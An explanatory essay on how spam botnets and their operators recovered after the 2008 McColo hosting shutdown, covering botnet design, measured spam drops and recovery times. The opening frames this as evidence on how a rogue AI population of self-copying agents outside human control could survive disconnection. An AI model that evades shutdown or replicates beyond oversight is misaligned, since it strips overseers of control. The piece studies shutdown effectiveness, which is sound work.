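# How quickly spam and malware operations recover after hosting shutdowns, and what that implies for a rogue AI population

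## What did the McColo shutdown disconnect?

In 2008, a large part of the world's spam (unsolicited bulk e-mail) depended on McColo, a web-hosting company in San Jose, California. On 11 November, the two networks that connected McColo to the rest of the internet stopped carrying its traffic. Spam fell sharply within hours, then climbed back over the following months. This was a hosting shutdown, an action that takes a whole hosting company or its network offline. Security companies and academics were already measuring spam closely, so there is a fairly detailed record of how criminal operations cope with losing their servers.

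A rogue AI population would be a set of AI agents that keep themselves running, and may copy themselves, under no human's control. They would need computers to run on, and people might try to stop them by disconnecting those computers. How long spammers stayed down after the McColo shutdown is one of the few pieces of real evidence about what such disconnections achieve.

### How a spam botnet worked

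Most spam in 2008 came from other people's computers. Criminals infected ordinary Windows PCs with malicious software (malware) that obeyed a remote operator. A PC in this state is a bot, and a botnet is a network of bots under one operator. The bots took their orders from a controller, a server that sends a botnet its instructions (security writers also say "command-and-control" or "C&C" server). Laid out in a line, the system looked like this:

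> spammer (paying customer) → controller (rented server) → bots (infected PCs) → recipients' mailboxes

*The Rise and Fall of Reactor Mailer* (Stern, 2009) gives the best step-by-step account of those arrows. Stern, who worked at IronPort, Cisco's e-mail security business, studied a spam service that a firm called Elphisoft sold by subscription. A customer created a "task", meaning a spam campaign, and the server split it into work units called atoms, each holding message templates, data files and a list of addresses. An infected PC requested an atom, sent the e-mails and reported back, and the server added up the reports so that the customer could follow the campaign. The malware on the PCs was called Srizbi, and most writers use that name for the whole botnet. Its operators recruited new PCs by trickery, for example by e-mailing links to what looked like videos of Hillary Clinton in February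 2008, during the US presidential primaries.

This design was meant to move the heavy work onto the victims' PCs. In earlier systems, the spammer's own data centre generated every message and relayed it through infected PCs, which took a lot of servers and bandwidth. From around 2004, according to SecureWorks, a security company in Atlanta, operators switched to sending each bot a template and an address list, which it used to generate and send the messages itself. A few servers could then direct a very large number of bots. Stern counted at least 25 servers behind Srizbi and, at the peak, nearly 260,000 infected PCs in a day, or roughly ten thousand PCs per server. IronPort estimated that these PCs sent as many as 80 billion messages a day at their peak.

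The design also had an obvious weak spot. A bot without a fresh template and fresh addresses has nothing to send.

### Hosts, upstream providers and complaints

A controller has to stay online around the clock, so operators rented proper servers for it from hosting providers, companies that rent out servers and their internet connection. A hosting provider buys that connection from an upstream provider, a network that sells access to the rest of the internet. Rasmussen (2009) ran a company that got fraudulent sites taken offline for the businesses they imitated. *Case studies in global criminal attacks* drew these relationships as a ladder, with the website owner at the bottom, then the hosting company, then the backbone network. Companies higher up are further from the abuse but have more reach.

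Hosting providers normally remove a customer when someone reports that the customer is running a criminal server. A bulletproof host ignores or deflects such complaints. *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet* (Mori, Esquivel and colleagues, 2009) calls McColo a bulletproof host because it kept customers online regardless of complaints.

McColo answered complaints, but the controller usually reappeared at a new address inside McColo's own network, as Stewart (2008) explained in *The Return of Warezov* a month before the shutdown. Stewart, who directed malware research at SecureWorks, added that McColo kept a few legitimate customers for deniability. Rasmussen recalled that McColo "looked pretty normal at first glance" and that researchers had spent months or years dealing with its support desk. Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists of spam sources, had been warning about McColo for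 several years.

Stewart did not want McColo shut down. He preferred to know where most of the bad traffic came from, because a known address is easy to block. He argued that if every bad host disappeared, criminals would run everything from networks of hacked home PCs, which would be harder to contain. He expected a shutdown to cut world spam roughly in half, but only until each operator found new hosting, "which wouldn't be long".

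### The cut on 11 November 2008

Brian Krebs, who wrote the *Washington Post*'s Security Fix blog, spent four months collecting evidence about McColo from security companies. *Spam Volume Drops When ISPs Terminate McColo* (Claburn, 2008) reports that he then took his findings to Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, the companies that sold McColo its connectivity. He contacted them on Monday 10 November, which led both to withdraw service on Tuesday. IronPort saw the connection go down at 1:30 p.m. Pacific time, according to Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered* (2008). Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* gives the date as 12 November, the first full day without McColo. The company stayed off the internet except for a few hours the following weekend, when it found another network to carry it.

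Two companies disconnected McColo by ending their business with it, without an order from a court or the police. A week later, Krebs (2008) noted in *How Can So Much Spam Come From One Place?* that nobody had charged McColo with a crime. A federal official told him privately that it had proven difficult to build a case that would convince a jury.

Benny Ng of Hurricane Electric told Krebs that his company had not acted earlier because there had been "no compelling overall picture" before the *Post*'s report. It watched blacklists of addresses that send spam, he said, but those would not have flagged the controllers at McColo. John Bambenek of the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks hacking trends, found this claim of ignorance about as believable as that of a motel owner who rents by the hour and is shocked by a prostitution raid. He may well be right about what the providers knew, but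 Ng's point about the blacklists holds, because the bots sent the mail and a controller could direct billions of messages without sending one.

The McColo shutdown disconnected more than spam operations. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) lists child sexual abuse images and fake pharmacies among the things McColo's customers hosted. Krebs, quoted in InternetNews' *Media Spotlight Scatters a Botnet Host*, adds sites that took payments for spam and abuse images, and sites that sold bogus anti-virus software. McColo also housed programs that searched the web for e-mail addresses to sell to spammers. Rasmussen relates a fraud-prevention executive's report that nearly $250,000 a day in fraudulent card purchases against his clients stopped completely that night. This is one vendor's account of its own customers, so it deserves some caution, but it is consistent with McColo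 hosting many kinds of operations.

### Which botnets lost their controllers

Sources commonly speak of six botnets. The best list is the one Stewart published before the shutdown, because it was not written to explain the fall in spam that followed. He named Rustock, Srizbi, Cutwail, Mega-D (which SecureWorks called Ozdok) and Gheg as having part or all of their main controllers at McColo. He also listed Warezov, which had just moved there after Atrivo, another notorious American host, lost its connections. SecureWorks had estimated the size of the larger botnets in April 2008.

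| Botnet | Estimated infected PCs, April 2008 | Estimated capacity, messages per day |
|---|---|---|
| Srizbi | 315,000 | 60 billion |
| Rustock | 150,000 | 30 billion |
| Cutwail | 125,000 | 16 billion |
| Mega-D | 35,000 | 10 billion |
| Gheg | not listed | not listed |
| Warezov | no longer visible | none |

Clayton also counts six, based on a later SecureWorks post. Krebs named only Srizbi, Rustock, Mega-D and Cutwail. Help Net Security's *Major spam botnets yet to recover after host shut-down* reports that the security company Marshal8e6 counted three, leaving out Cutwail. A report circulated by Information Security News placed another botnet, Asprox, at McColo alongside Rustock.

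Stewart's words "part or all" probably explain much of the disagreement, since a botnet with one controller at McColo could have others elsewhere. Two months after the shutdown, Stewart (2009) described Cutwail as one of the few major botnets to feel little impact, and its output had gone up. Srizbi, Rustock and Mega-D can be linked to the shutdown most safely because they appear on Stewart's, Krebs's and Marshal8e6's lists.

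The claim that McColo's customers were behind 75 percent of the world's spam comes from Krebs's blog post of 11 November. The pseudonymous n3td3v (2008) quoted its opening on a mailing list, in *McColo*. The post credits unnamed "security experts" with the view that McColo was responsible for facilitating more than 75 percent of each day's junk mail. Virus Bulletin's *Disconnection of dubious provider sees spam levels plummet* (2008) reports the figure as something people believed, while Computerworld's *Hosting firm shutdown forces botnets to relocate* (2008) gives it as "by some estimates, at times up to" 75 percent. Some readers thought the mail itself was sent from McColo, and Schneier (2008) later added a note to *Most Spam Came from a Single Web Hosting Firm* explaining that McColo was where most of the spam-sending bots got their instructions.

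None of these accounts supports the 75 percent figure with a measurement. It is roughly consistent with the capacities that SecureWorks published in April for ten botnets, which add up to about 136 billion messages a day. Srizbi, Rustock and Mega-D make up 100 billion of that, or 74 percent. The match may well be luck, since the estimates were seven months old and covered capacity rather than output. Each botnet's share of spam also depended heavily on where it was measured. Mori and colleagues found that Srizbi sent 11 to 15 percent of the spam reaching the University of Wisconsin in early 2008, but 30 to 45 percent of the spam reaching a company in Tokyo that spring and summer. The 75 percent figure is best read as an informed guess about who controlled the machines sending the spam.

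### The infected computers kept running

The shutdown disconnected the botnets' control servers but left hundreds of thousands of infected PCs around the world running the malware and trying to reach them. Two days later, Virus Bulletin pointed out that the machines that had sent the spam were still active, and predicted that the spam would return once the spammers found new providers. The operators were still free and still had their software and customers. McColo's servers also remained in their building in San Jose.

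The hijacked PCs, the most expensive part of the system, survived the shutdown, so an operator could resume business by renting a server elsewhere and getting the bots to find it. Getting the bots to find it could be hard, because some malware contained fixed McColo addresses. Spamhaus expected the gangs to have to infect many new computers with versions that used other addresses.

These idle machines are easy to miss in the data, because researchers in 2008 counted bots by the mail they sent. Mori and colleagues estimated the size of Srizbi, whose network traffic had a recognisable fingerprint, by comparing the infected machines seen at two unrelated sites. If one site sees *A* machines in a day, the other sees *B*, and *C* appear at both, the total is about *A* × *B* / *C*, assuming bots pick their targets at random. For April 2008 this gave 210,000 to 275,000 Srizbi machines a day. The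 method cannot detect a bot that sends nothing, so Srizbi's disappearance from the team's traffic records on the day of the shutdown shows that the machines had stopped sending, but not that they were clean.

### Three ways to time a recovery

Recovery time is the time from a shutdown until a stated measure returns to its earlier level. At least three measures are sensible for a spam operation, and they can produce quite different recovery times.

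The narrowest kind of recovery is the return of the controllers, when an operator has servers online again and the bots are taking instructions from them. Mail companies see, and newspapers report, the return of spam volume, which is a total across all botnets, including those that had no connection to McColo. The return of paying customers depends on whether the spammers who rented a botnet go back to it, rent another one or give up.

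Total spam and individual botnets could recover separately because botnet owners and spammers were mostly different people. Stewart wrote in January 2009 that most of the top botnets had simple web interfaces, which made it very easy for a spammer to switch from one to another. He believed that many had moved from the botnets that were down to the ones still working. If so, total spam could recover while a particular botnet stayed down, and a botnet could get its controllers back but find that its clients had left. For example, Stern reports that Srizbi's controllers were back online within two weeks, but two months after the shutdown Stewart still described the botnet as not having recovered.

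The customers are the hardest of the three to observe. Researchers can probe controllers and count spam, but nobody outside the business had a list of who was renting what. Stewart inferred the migration from a rise in Cutwail's output just after its rivals went silent, and he wrote only that Cutwail had "probably" picked up some of their customers.

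## How far did spam fall after McColo went offline?

Spamhaus estimated that spam fell by about 60 percent, and reported that published estimates ranged from 5 to 90 percent. Nobody could count all the world's spam, so each company or university counted what reached its own or its customers' servers, using different methods. Those that counted mail as it arrived mostly found falls of 50 to 70 percent. About 60 percent is a reasonable single figure, although many people who ran mail servers would have noticed a much smaller fall.

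Most of the estimates come from companies that sold mail filtering. Google's *2008* (2009) used data from Postini, its filtering service for businesses. Scoop's *Spam Levels Rise Again, Post-McColo* (2008) gives a joint estimate from Symantec and MessageLabs, and eWeek's *Malware, Spam Dip in November* gives one from Fortinet. Krebs's *Host of Internet Spam Groups is Cut Off* (2008) quoted a figure from IronPort on the evening of the shutdown, and Computerworld's *Spam levels climb as criminals replace crippled botnets* (2008) quoted a different IronPort figure four weeks later. Marshal8e6 also gave two figures, the later one through the news site ITWeb.

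*Unprecedented Drop in Spam* (Warner, 2008) gives figures from the spam archive at the University of Alabama at Birmingham and from the public counter of SpamCop, a spam-reporting service. Mail staff at the University of California, Davis, compared the day of the shutdown with the day after.

| Who counted | What they counted | Fall | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spamhaus | Raw attempts to deliver spam | about 60% | Spamhaus |
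| Google | Spam to business customers, on over 2 billion mail connections a day | 70% | Google |
| IronPort | Estimated spam messages sent worldwide | 41%, 58% and 66% | Computerworld, Krebs |
| Marshal8e6 | Spam received by a sample of domains worldwide | "as much as 70 percent", later "over 50%" | Help Net Security, ITWeb |
| Symantec and MessageLabs | Spam levels | 65% | Scoop |
| University of Alabama at Birmingham | Spam reaching its archive | 65–70% | Warner |
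| SpamCop | Spam messages per second | 60% or 73% | Claburn, Warner |
| UC Davis | Messages its servers scored as "high spam" | about 70% | UC Davis |
| MX Logic | Spam volume, estimated by an executive | 50% | Claburn |
| Fortinet | Overall spam levels worldwide | 37% | eWeek |

### Which day, and compared with what?

IronPort's three figures probably describe the same fall in spam. The day after the shutdown, IronPort told Computerworld that spam had dropped 41 percent, from an October average of 190 billion messages a day to 112 billion. Krebs reported IronPort's figure as 66 percent as of Tuesday evening, which fits the "two-thirds" in a headline on his blog. In December, IronPort reported a 58 percent fall, from 153 billion messages on the day McColo went offline to 64.1 billion just afterwards.

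The figures of 112 billion and 153 billion are both for Tuesday 11 November, so they can't cover the same hours. McColo lost its connection at 1:30 p.m. Pacific time. If spam was sent at a rate of 153 billion messages a day until then and 64.1 billion afterwards, the average for the whole day would be about 114 billion, close to IronPort's first figure. The later rate of 64.1 billion is 66 percent below the October average. This is a reconstruction from the published numbers, and IronPort may have calculated them differently, but it would mean that the 41 percent drop included hours before the shutdown.

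SpamCop's counter shows the same effect on a smaller scale. It dropped abruptly from 30 messages a second to around 8, a fall of 73 percent. The 24-hour average was 11.9 a second, 60 percent below the previous month's average of 30.1. Fortinet's low figure comes from a report on all of November. If it was a monthly average, it included ten ordinary days before the shutdown.

The choice of baseline also affects how long the recovery seems to take. In IronPort's data, a return to 153 billion messages a day would bring spam back to its level on the day of the shutdown, but still leave it about a fifth below its October average. Google's data showed spam peaking for 2008 on 23 April, more than six months before McColo went down, so measuring from that peak would give a bigger fall and a longer recovery.

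### Spam as a share of all mail

Some companies published spam as a percentage of all mail, which changes much less than the amount of spam does. If a fraction *s* of mail is spam, there are *s* / (1 − *s*) spam messages for every legitimate one. Securelist's *Spam Evolution*, a report by the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab, put spam at 79.9 percent of mail on the Russian internet in October 2008 and 50.5 percent on 13 November. The ratio of spam to legitimate mail fell from about four to about one, a drop of 74 percent. Kaspersky itself said spam had fallen by two thirds.

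The calculation assumes that the amount of legitimate mail stayed the same, which it probably didn't. November 11 is a public holiday in the United States, France and some other countries. Offices send little mail on a holiday and then catch up, so spam's share would have dropped on the Wednesday even if spammers had carried on as normal.

Stephane's *Analysis of spam volume since the McColo Corp affair* gives both spam's share of mail and the change in total mail for customers of Altospam, a French filtering company that serves businesses. Between 11 and 12 November, spam fell from 91.81 to 74.13 percent of their mail, while total mail fell by 36 percent. If legitimate mail had stayed constant, the change in spam's share would imply a 74 percent fall in spam. Taking the fall in total mail into account, spam fell by 48 percent, because legitimate mail roughly doubled from one day to the next.

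The same thing may explain a gap in MX Logic's numbers. Warner noted that spam on its network went from 85 percent of mail to 64.1 percent, which implies that spam volume fell 68 percent if legitimate mail stayed constant, but an MX Logic executive said it fell 50 percent.

UC Davis's count of high-scoring spam fell from 614,000 messages to 184,000 overnight, but its staff pointed out that the Tuesday had been a federal holiday, that a wave of "Obama impeached" phishing messages had just ended, and that other anti-spam measures might have helped. They also said the timing might be a coincidence. Data from a single site can't rule that out, but the events of the following weekend make it hard to believe for spam as a whole. When McColo briefly came back online on Saturday 15 November, Spamhaus saw the bots controlled from McColo start sending spam again. Kaspersky's figure for spam as a percentage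 of mail also rose sharply that weekend and fell on the Monday and Tuesday. This is weaker evidence, since legitimate mail always drops at weekends, which raises spam's share.

### Counting before or after a blocklist

Spamhaus had an explanation for the very low estimates. When another computer connects to a mail server, the server can look up its address on a blocklist and refuse the connection before it receives any message. Whatever gets past this goes to a content filter, which has to examine each message. Spamhaus's own blocklists cover infected computers and addresses, such as home broadband lines, that should not deliver mail directly. It said these stopped most botnet spam all of the time. Anyone who counted spam after the blocklist stage was therefore seeing very little botnet spam even before McColo went offline.

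A made-up example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a mail provider receives a million spam messages a day, 800,000 from botnets and 200,000 from ordinary-looking servers. Its blocklist stops 98 percent of the botnet spam but only 60 percent of the rest, or about 90 percent overall. That rate is realistic. Route Fifty's *Microsoft targets botnets in software security report* (2010) gives Microsoft's figure of more than 90 percent for spam blocked at the network's edge that year. Now suppose a shutdown cuts botnet spam by three quarters.

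| Spam messages per day | Before shutdown | After shutdown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving from botnets | 800,000 | 200,000 | −75% |
| Arriving from elsewhere | 200,000 | 200,000 | none |
| **Total before the blocklist** | 1,000,000 | 400,000 | **−60%** |
| Botnet spam that gets past | 16,000 | 4,000 | −75% |
| Other spam that gets past | 80,000 | 80,000 | none |
| **Total after the blocklist** | 96,000 | 84,000 | **−12.5%** |

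The provider would log 60 percent fewer refused connections, but its users would barely notice a change. If the blocklist stopped 99.5 percent of botnet spam, the amount of spam getting past it would fall by less than 4 percent, about the bottom of the range that Spamhaus reported.

The blocklist hides the fall only because it catches a larger share of botnet spam than of other spam. If it stopped 90 percent of both, the count would fall by 60 percent whether taken before or after filtering. Spamhaus advised anyone whose delivered spam had dropped by more than 30 percent to consider filtering connections. The advice promoted Spamhaus's own product, but it also follows from the arithmetic, since a large drop in delivered spam means that a lot of botnet spam had been getting through.

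### What a British internet provider measured

The best test of this explanation is a study by Clayton, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, because he had data from several filtering stages at the same company. He examined incoming mail at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers, both individuals and small and medium-sized businesses. The data ran from 6 October to 24 November 2008, including five full weeks before the week of the shutdown. Legitimate mail stayed fairly steady, at 1.1 to 1.6 million messages on most weekdays, while spam dropped sharply from the Tuesday when McColo went offline. Spam had also varied hugely from day to day before the shutdown and varied much less afterwards. Clayton took the earlier swings as a sign that a few large senders had been responsible for much of the spam.

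The provider rejected a lot of mail before content filtering. Depending on the customer, it might refuse senders on a Spamhaus blocklist, reject all mail to an address under attack, or require strict compliance with the mail protocol. It also used greylisting, which temporarily rejects mail from unfamiliar senders. Spam programs, unlike legitimate servers, usually don't try again later.

These checks discarded between 32 and 56 percent of spam before the shutdown, depending on the day. Afterwards they discarded a steadier 43 percent or so, near the middle of the earlier range, so the checks as a whole did not become much more or less effective. If total spam fell by 60 percent, for example, the amount reaching the content filter fell by between 48 and 66 percent, depending on the earlier day used for comparison. The gap between the two declines is much smaller than in the made-up example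 because the provider applied its stricter rules only to some customers, so a lot of botnet spam was still reaching the content filter before the shutdown.

Two of the individual checks changed far more. One, which the provider ran for a few of its customers, rejected mail sent to addresses that did not exist. It rejected 900,000 messages on some days before the shutdown and only about 50,000 a day afterwards, a fall of up to 94 percent. The McColo botnets were evidently using address lists full of dead or invented addresses. A company that counted only these rejections would have reported a fall at the top of Spamhaus's range.

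The other check was a blacklist of sending addresses, which again covered only a few customers. The provider kept adjusting it, so Clayton could use its data only for the first half of November. The number of messages the blacklist caught fell by a larger percentage than total spam. This supports Spamhaus's argument, because it means the lost spam was disproportionately the kind a blacklist would have stopped anyway.

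Clayton asked whether the shutdown had removed only "easy to block" spam, which would matter less than removing spam that was hard to block. The answer from his data is somewhere in between. Invalid-address checks and blacklists, which discard spam with little computation, became much less useful, but the content filter, which needs more computation, also had less spam to process. He concluded that the disconnection was good but that some providers "will have been less impressed than others". I think this slightly understates the benefit, since the simpler checks caught less mainly because there was less for them to catch.

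### Differences between places

The size of the drop also depended on whose addresses the spammers had. Mori and colleagues found a drop of roughly 40 to 50 percent at a company in Tokyo and at a small site on a research network. They counted attempted spam, including messages that greylisting turned away, so a blocklist can't explain why they found a smaller drop than Google or Spamhaus did. However, they compared months rather than days, and the Tokyo logs have no data for the months around the shutdown. The Tokyo company logged 10.9 million spam messages in January 2009, 38 percent fewer than in July 2008 but 57 percent fewer than in June 2008.

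In the Tokyo logs, the Srizbi botnet accounts for about three quarters of the drop in spam between June 2008 and January 2009. It sent the company 11.3 million spam messages in June and only 0.6 million in January. Losing Srizbi would have made less difference at the University of Wisconsin, where it had sent a much smaller share of the spam.

In *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown*, DiBenedetto, Massey and colleagues (2009) looked at the senders instead. They compared reputation data from before and after the shutdown, using a large security vendor's ratings of internet addresses by whether they had been sending spam. They found fewer spammers, with reductions in 87 percent of the regions that sent spam. That figure counts reductions of any size, so it shows how widespread the effect was but not how large. A widespread effect would be expected, since the infected PCs were in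 many regions.

Yet the number of sources identified as spammers kept rising throughout, probably because reputation lists add new addresses faster than they drop old ones. Such lists can grow even while many of the machines on them are sending nothing. Home internet connections also change address, often daily, so one infected PC can appear on a list many times. The shutdown would have appeared to have no effect if judged by the number of known spam sources.

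## How long did spam take to return to its earlier level?

Spam took 12 to 20 weeks to return to its earlier level after the McColo shutdown, according to the companies that reported a full recovery. Hines (2009) reported in *So Long McColo Lows, Oh Well* that Symantec saw pre-shutdown volumes again in the first week of February 2009, 12 weeks after the shutdown. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) puts the return in the second half of March, 18 to 20 weeks after the shutdown. Other companies were still counting much less spam than before at that point.

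Google's date is the better documented of the two because Google states its measure, a seven-day average of spam to its business customers, and compares it with the level just before the shutdown.

### From November to April

Spam stayed low for about two weeks, apart from the weekend when McColo briefly came back. About ten days after the shutdown, Marshal8e6 still measured a 70 percent drop in spam and had not seen the infected machines return, according to eWeek's *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover*.

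*Spam Levels Creep Back Up 2 Weeks After McColo Shutdown* (Prince, 2008) reported on 25 November that spam volumes at MessageLabs had doubled in a week. After a fall of 65 percent, a doubling from the low point would have brought spam to about 70 percent of its earlier level. The mix of messages was also returning to what it had been. Messages with HTML formatting made up more than 55 percent of spam before the shutdown, about 34 percent afterwards, and 55 percent again by 25 November.

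From December onwards, there are enough readings for a table. Symantec's December figure comes from Hines (2008), *Spam Back to 80 Percent Pre-McColo*. iTnews' *Spammers still reeling from McColo bust* (2009) compares Symantec's and McAfee's figures for January, and Symantec's *January 2009 MessageLabs Intelligence Report* (2009) gives one for MessageLabs. IronPort's figure comes from *Report Says Spam Arms Race Escalating*, for which InternetNews spoke to the company again about four months after the shutdown. McAfee's March figure comes from a news agency story, *Spam down but 'zombie' armies growing* (2009), and the last row comes from Symantec's *State of Spam* (2009). The percentages for Google in January, for IronPort, and for McAfee in March are calculated from the published numbers.

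| Date | Who counted | Level compared with before the shutdown | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December | Symantec | 80% | Hines |
| Mid-January | Symantec | 80% | iTnews |
| Mid-January | McAfee | as low as 60% | iTnews |
| 26 January | Google | about 77% | Google |
| 27 January | MessageLabs | 80–90% | Symantec |
| First week of February | Symantec | 100% | Hines |
| About mid-March | IronPort | 70–75% of the October level | *Report Says Spam Arms Race Escalating* |
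| March | McAfee | 65% of the 2008 average | *Spam down but 'zombie' armies growing* |
| Second half of March | Google | 100% | Google |
| April | Symantec | 91% | Symantec |

Symantec's figures appear to go backwards, from a full recovery in February to 91 percent in April. The two figures most likely come from different data. eWeek (2009) attributes the February date to MessageLabs, which Symantec had recently bought and which published its own reports.

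MessageLabs may also have caught a temporary spike. HITB's *Spam Spiked, then Slowed in February* (2009) reports that spam reached 79.5 percent of mail at the start of the month but averaged 73.3 percent for the whole month. That is about 3.9 spam messages for each legitimate one during the spike, against 2.7 for the month. If the volume of legitimate mail was steady, a measurement taken during the spike would have shown about 40 percent more spam than the February average. The 12-week figure is therefore less reliable than Google's.

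Computerworld's *Spam recovers from a knockout blow* (2009) reports that Richard Cox of Spamhaus agreed with Google that spam was back at its old level, and that SpamCop's data showed a rebound. DiBenedetto and colleagues also found a full return in their security vendor's data. *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009) gives a recovery time of four months, but that is Google's figure, not a separate measurement.

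### Why the recovery times differ

The difference is partly due to whose mail each company counted. In *McColo and SPAM*, an early December exchange on a network operators' mailing list, Kelly (2008) wrote that spam at an Irish hosting company had fallen dramatically and was gradually returning, but was "not back full tilt yet". Another operator, who received more than two million messages a day, had seen no decrease. A commenter on Schneier's blog wrote on 17 November that the load on his servers was already back to normal.

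At the other extreme, spam at the Tokyo company that Mori and colleagues studied stayed at about half its peak for more than four months, and the company's network operator said it was still lower in early May. Srizbi accounted for only 2 percent of the company's spam in March 2009, and other botnets had evidently not filled the gap it left. Spam at the small research site in the same study was almost back to its earlier level by April.

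The measured recovery depends on the baseline as much as the measured fall did. The Tokyo company's spam in March 2009 was 77 percent of its July 2008 total but only 54 percent of June's. IronPort's figure of 140 to 150 billion messages a day was at least 25 percent below the 200 billion it now gave for October, but within about 8 percent of the 153 billion it had given for the day McColo went offline.

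Comparing November with March can confuse seasonal changes in spam with recovery. IronPort normally saw a big rise towards the end of the year, and Tech Monitor (2009) reports that McAfee usually saw another in March but did not in 2009. Comparing the same quarter in different years avoids this problem. McAfee's count for the first quarter of 2009 was 20 percent lower than a year earlier, but that quarter includes January and February, so the count is weak evidence of whether spam had recovered by the end of March.

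### Would spam have grown anyway?

Spam's return to its old level is a full recovery only if it would have stayed at that level without the shutdown. If it would have kept growing, the shutdown's effect lasted until spam reached the level it would otherwise have had, which could be much later.

It isn't clear how fast spam was growing. Google's spam figures for 2008 were 25 percent higher than for 2007, but Google also said that levels had been fairly constant just before the shutdown. It later gave average daily growth rates of about 1 percent for the first quarter of 2008, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.01 percent for the next three quarters, and 1.2 percent for the first quarter of 2009.

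These can't be ordinary compound growth rates. Growth of 1 percent a day would multiply spam by about 2.5 in a quarter. The rate for the last quarter of 2008 is also slightly positive, even though spam fell by 70 percent halfway through the quarter and had not recovered by the end. Google may have averaged the daily percentage changes, which exaggerates growth when volumes fluctuate. For example, a doubling followed by a halving averages to 25 percent growth a day but leaves spam where it started. The rates are still some evidence that growth slowed during 2008.

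If spam would have grown by 25 percent a year without the shutdown, it would have been about 8 percent above its November level after 18 weeks. If it instead recovered in a straight line from one third of its old level, and kept climbing at the same pace after 18 weeks, it would have caught up with that trend two to three weeks later.

After a surge in the second quarter of 2009, spam fell back, and Google's *Q3'09 Spam & Virus Trends from Postini* (2009) puts the third quarter on par with the same quarter of 2008. Measured against 25 percent annual growth, spam had still not recovered after ten months. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reports that spam in the first quarter of 2010 was only 6 percent above the first quarter of 2009, when it had been below its old level for most of the quarter.

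It would be a stretch to attribute all of that to the McColo shutdown, because growth had already slowed before November 2008 and several other takedowns followed in 2009. The assumption of no growth fits the months just before the shutdown better, so Google's 18 to 20 weeks is a reasonable estimate, though the true effect may have lasted longer.

### What people expected at the time

Nilesh Bhandari, a product manager at IronPort, told Computerworld the day after the McColo shutdown that spam would return to its usual levels "in a few days or a few weeks". In a passage that Schneier quoted, Bhandari expected this to take about a week and spam to reach its highest level ever over the holidays. The dip after Atrivo lost its connections in September had disappeared within three days, and he expected recovery from the McColo shutdown to take a little longer.

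Kee Hinckley, who ran a company called Somewhere, predicted on the North American Network Operators Group mailing list that the infected PCs would be spamming again "inside of a week". The shutdown had not affected the PCs or the people controlling them, and he thought only the loss of the criminals' payment processors might cause a delay.

Total spam took at least 12 weeks to return, although Bhandari had expected it to take one. Four months later, he reported volumes at least a quarter below October's. Hinckley's forecast was more accurate because it was about the machines rather than the volume of spam. MessageLabs saw two botnets, Asprox and Rustock, active again by 25 November, so Hinckley's forecast was off by about a week for those.

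Matt Sergeant, an anti-spam specialist at MessageLabs, made the opposite mistake when he told Prince that spam would not return to its old levels without Srizbi, which he said had once sent half of all spam and was now defunct. By Google's count, spam did return to those levels, and Srizbi's tiny share of the Tokyo company's mail suggests that other botnets sent most of the spam behind the recovery.

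Forecasts made in January, with two months of data, were more accurate. Duncan (2009), in *Spam Levels Rising After McColo Shutdown*, reported that some spam fighters expected a full return by the end of that month, only days before Symantec's date. Google forecast on 26 January that spam would return "within a few months", and by its count this happened about two months later.

### How much spam did the shutdown prevent?

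Recovery time doesn't measure how far spam fell or how quickly it rose before reaching its earlier level. The total amount of spam lost reflects both, and can be expressed in weeks of normal output.

If spam falls to one third of its normal level and then recovers at a steady rate, the shortfall shrinks from two thirds to zero and averages one third. Spammers therefore lose *T* / 3 weeks of normal output over a recovery of *T* weeks, which is 6 weeks for an 18-week recovery and 4 weeks for a 12-week one. At IronPort's figure of 153 billion messages a day, 6 weeks of output is about 6.4 trillion messages, although filters would have stopped most of them.

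The answer depends heavily on the assumption that spam recovers in a straight line. If spam instead stays at the bottom for *a* weeks before climbing in a straight line, the loss becomes (*T* + *a*) / 3 weeks. The table gives the loss for several paths, all starting from a fall to one third of the earlier level.

| Path back to the old level | Loss if it takes 12 weeks | Loss if it takes 18 weeks |
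|---|---|---|
| Straight line from the start | 4.0 weeks | 6.0 weeks |
| Flat for two weeks, then a straight line | 4.7 weeks | 6.7 weeks |
| Flat for two thirds of the time, then a fast return | 6.7 weeks | 10.0 weeks |
| Back to 80% in one third of the time, then a slow finish | 2.5 weeks | 3.8 weeks |

Spammers lose 10 weeks of output in an 18-week recovery that starts slowly and ends quickly, more than twice what they lose in an 18-week recovery that starts quickly.

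The published readings suggest that spam did not follow the slow-start path. If Google's spam stayed at 30 percent of its earlier level for two weeks, then rose steadily to 77 percent by 26 January and 100 percent by mid-March, the total loss equaled about 6.3 weeks of spam at the earlier level. Symantec and MessageLabs recorded a faster start, with spam at 35 percent just after the shutdown, about 70 percent on 25 November, 80 percent on 23 December, roughly 85 percent in late January and 100 percent a week later. Joining those points with straight lines gives a loss of only about 3 weeks, though this treats two sets of data as one.

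These figures also assume that spam would have stayed level without the shutdown. Growth of 25 percent a year would add a little under a week's worth of spam to the loss over 18 weeks.

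## How did the displaced botnet controllers get back online?

Rustock's operators regained control of some of their infected PCs four days after the McColo shutdown. Srizbi's operators needed two weeks, and Mega-D's needed about four weeks. Renting new servers was easier than getting the bots to contact them, which depended on what the operators had written into the malware before McColo went offline.

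### A weekend connection through TeliaSonera

On Saturday 15 November, McColo reached the internet again through TeliaSonera, a Swedish provider with a node in San Jose. Spamhaus traced the connection to a reseller of TeliaSonera's bandwidth. Slashdot's *McColo Briefly Returns, Hands Off Botnet Control* quotes a news report that McColo used an existing backup arrangement. According to Softpedia, TeliaSonera's security department began disconnecting McColo within hours of receiving complaints, so TeliaSonera probably hadn't known who the customer was.

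Spamhaus says the connection lasted no more than a few hours, but according to the report on Slashdot, it lasted about 12. Messages on the North American Network Operators Group mailing list show McColo online at 7:22 p.m. Pacific time on Saturday and offline again by 10:35 the next morning, but they don't show when the connection began or exactly when it ended.

During that time, the security company Trend Micro saw McColo send as much as 15 megabytes of data a second to servers in Russia. If that rate had held, McColo would have moved about 160 gigabytes in three hours or 650 in 12. A list of a billion e-mail addresses takes up roughly 25 gigabytes, so even three hours would have been enough to move a lot of customer records and address lists.

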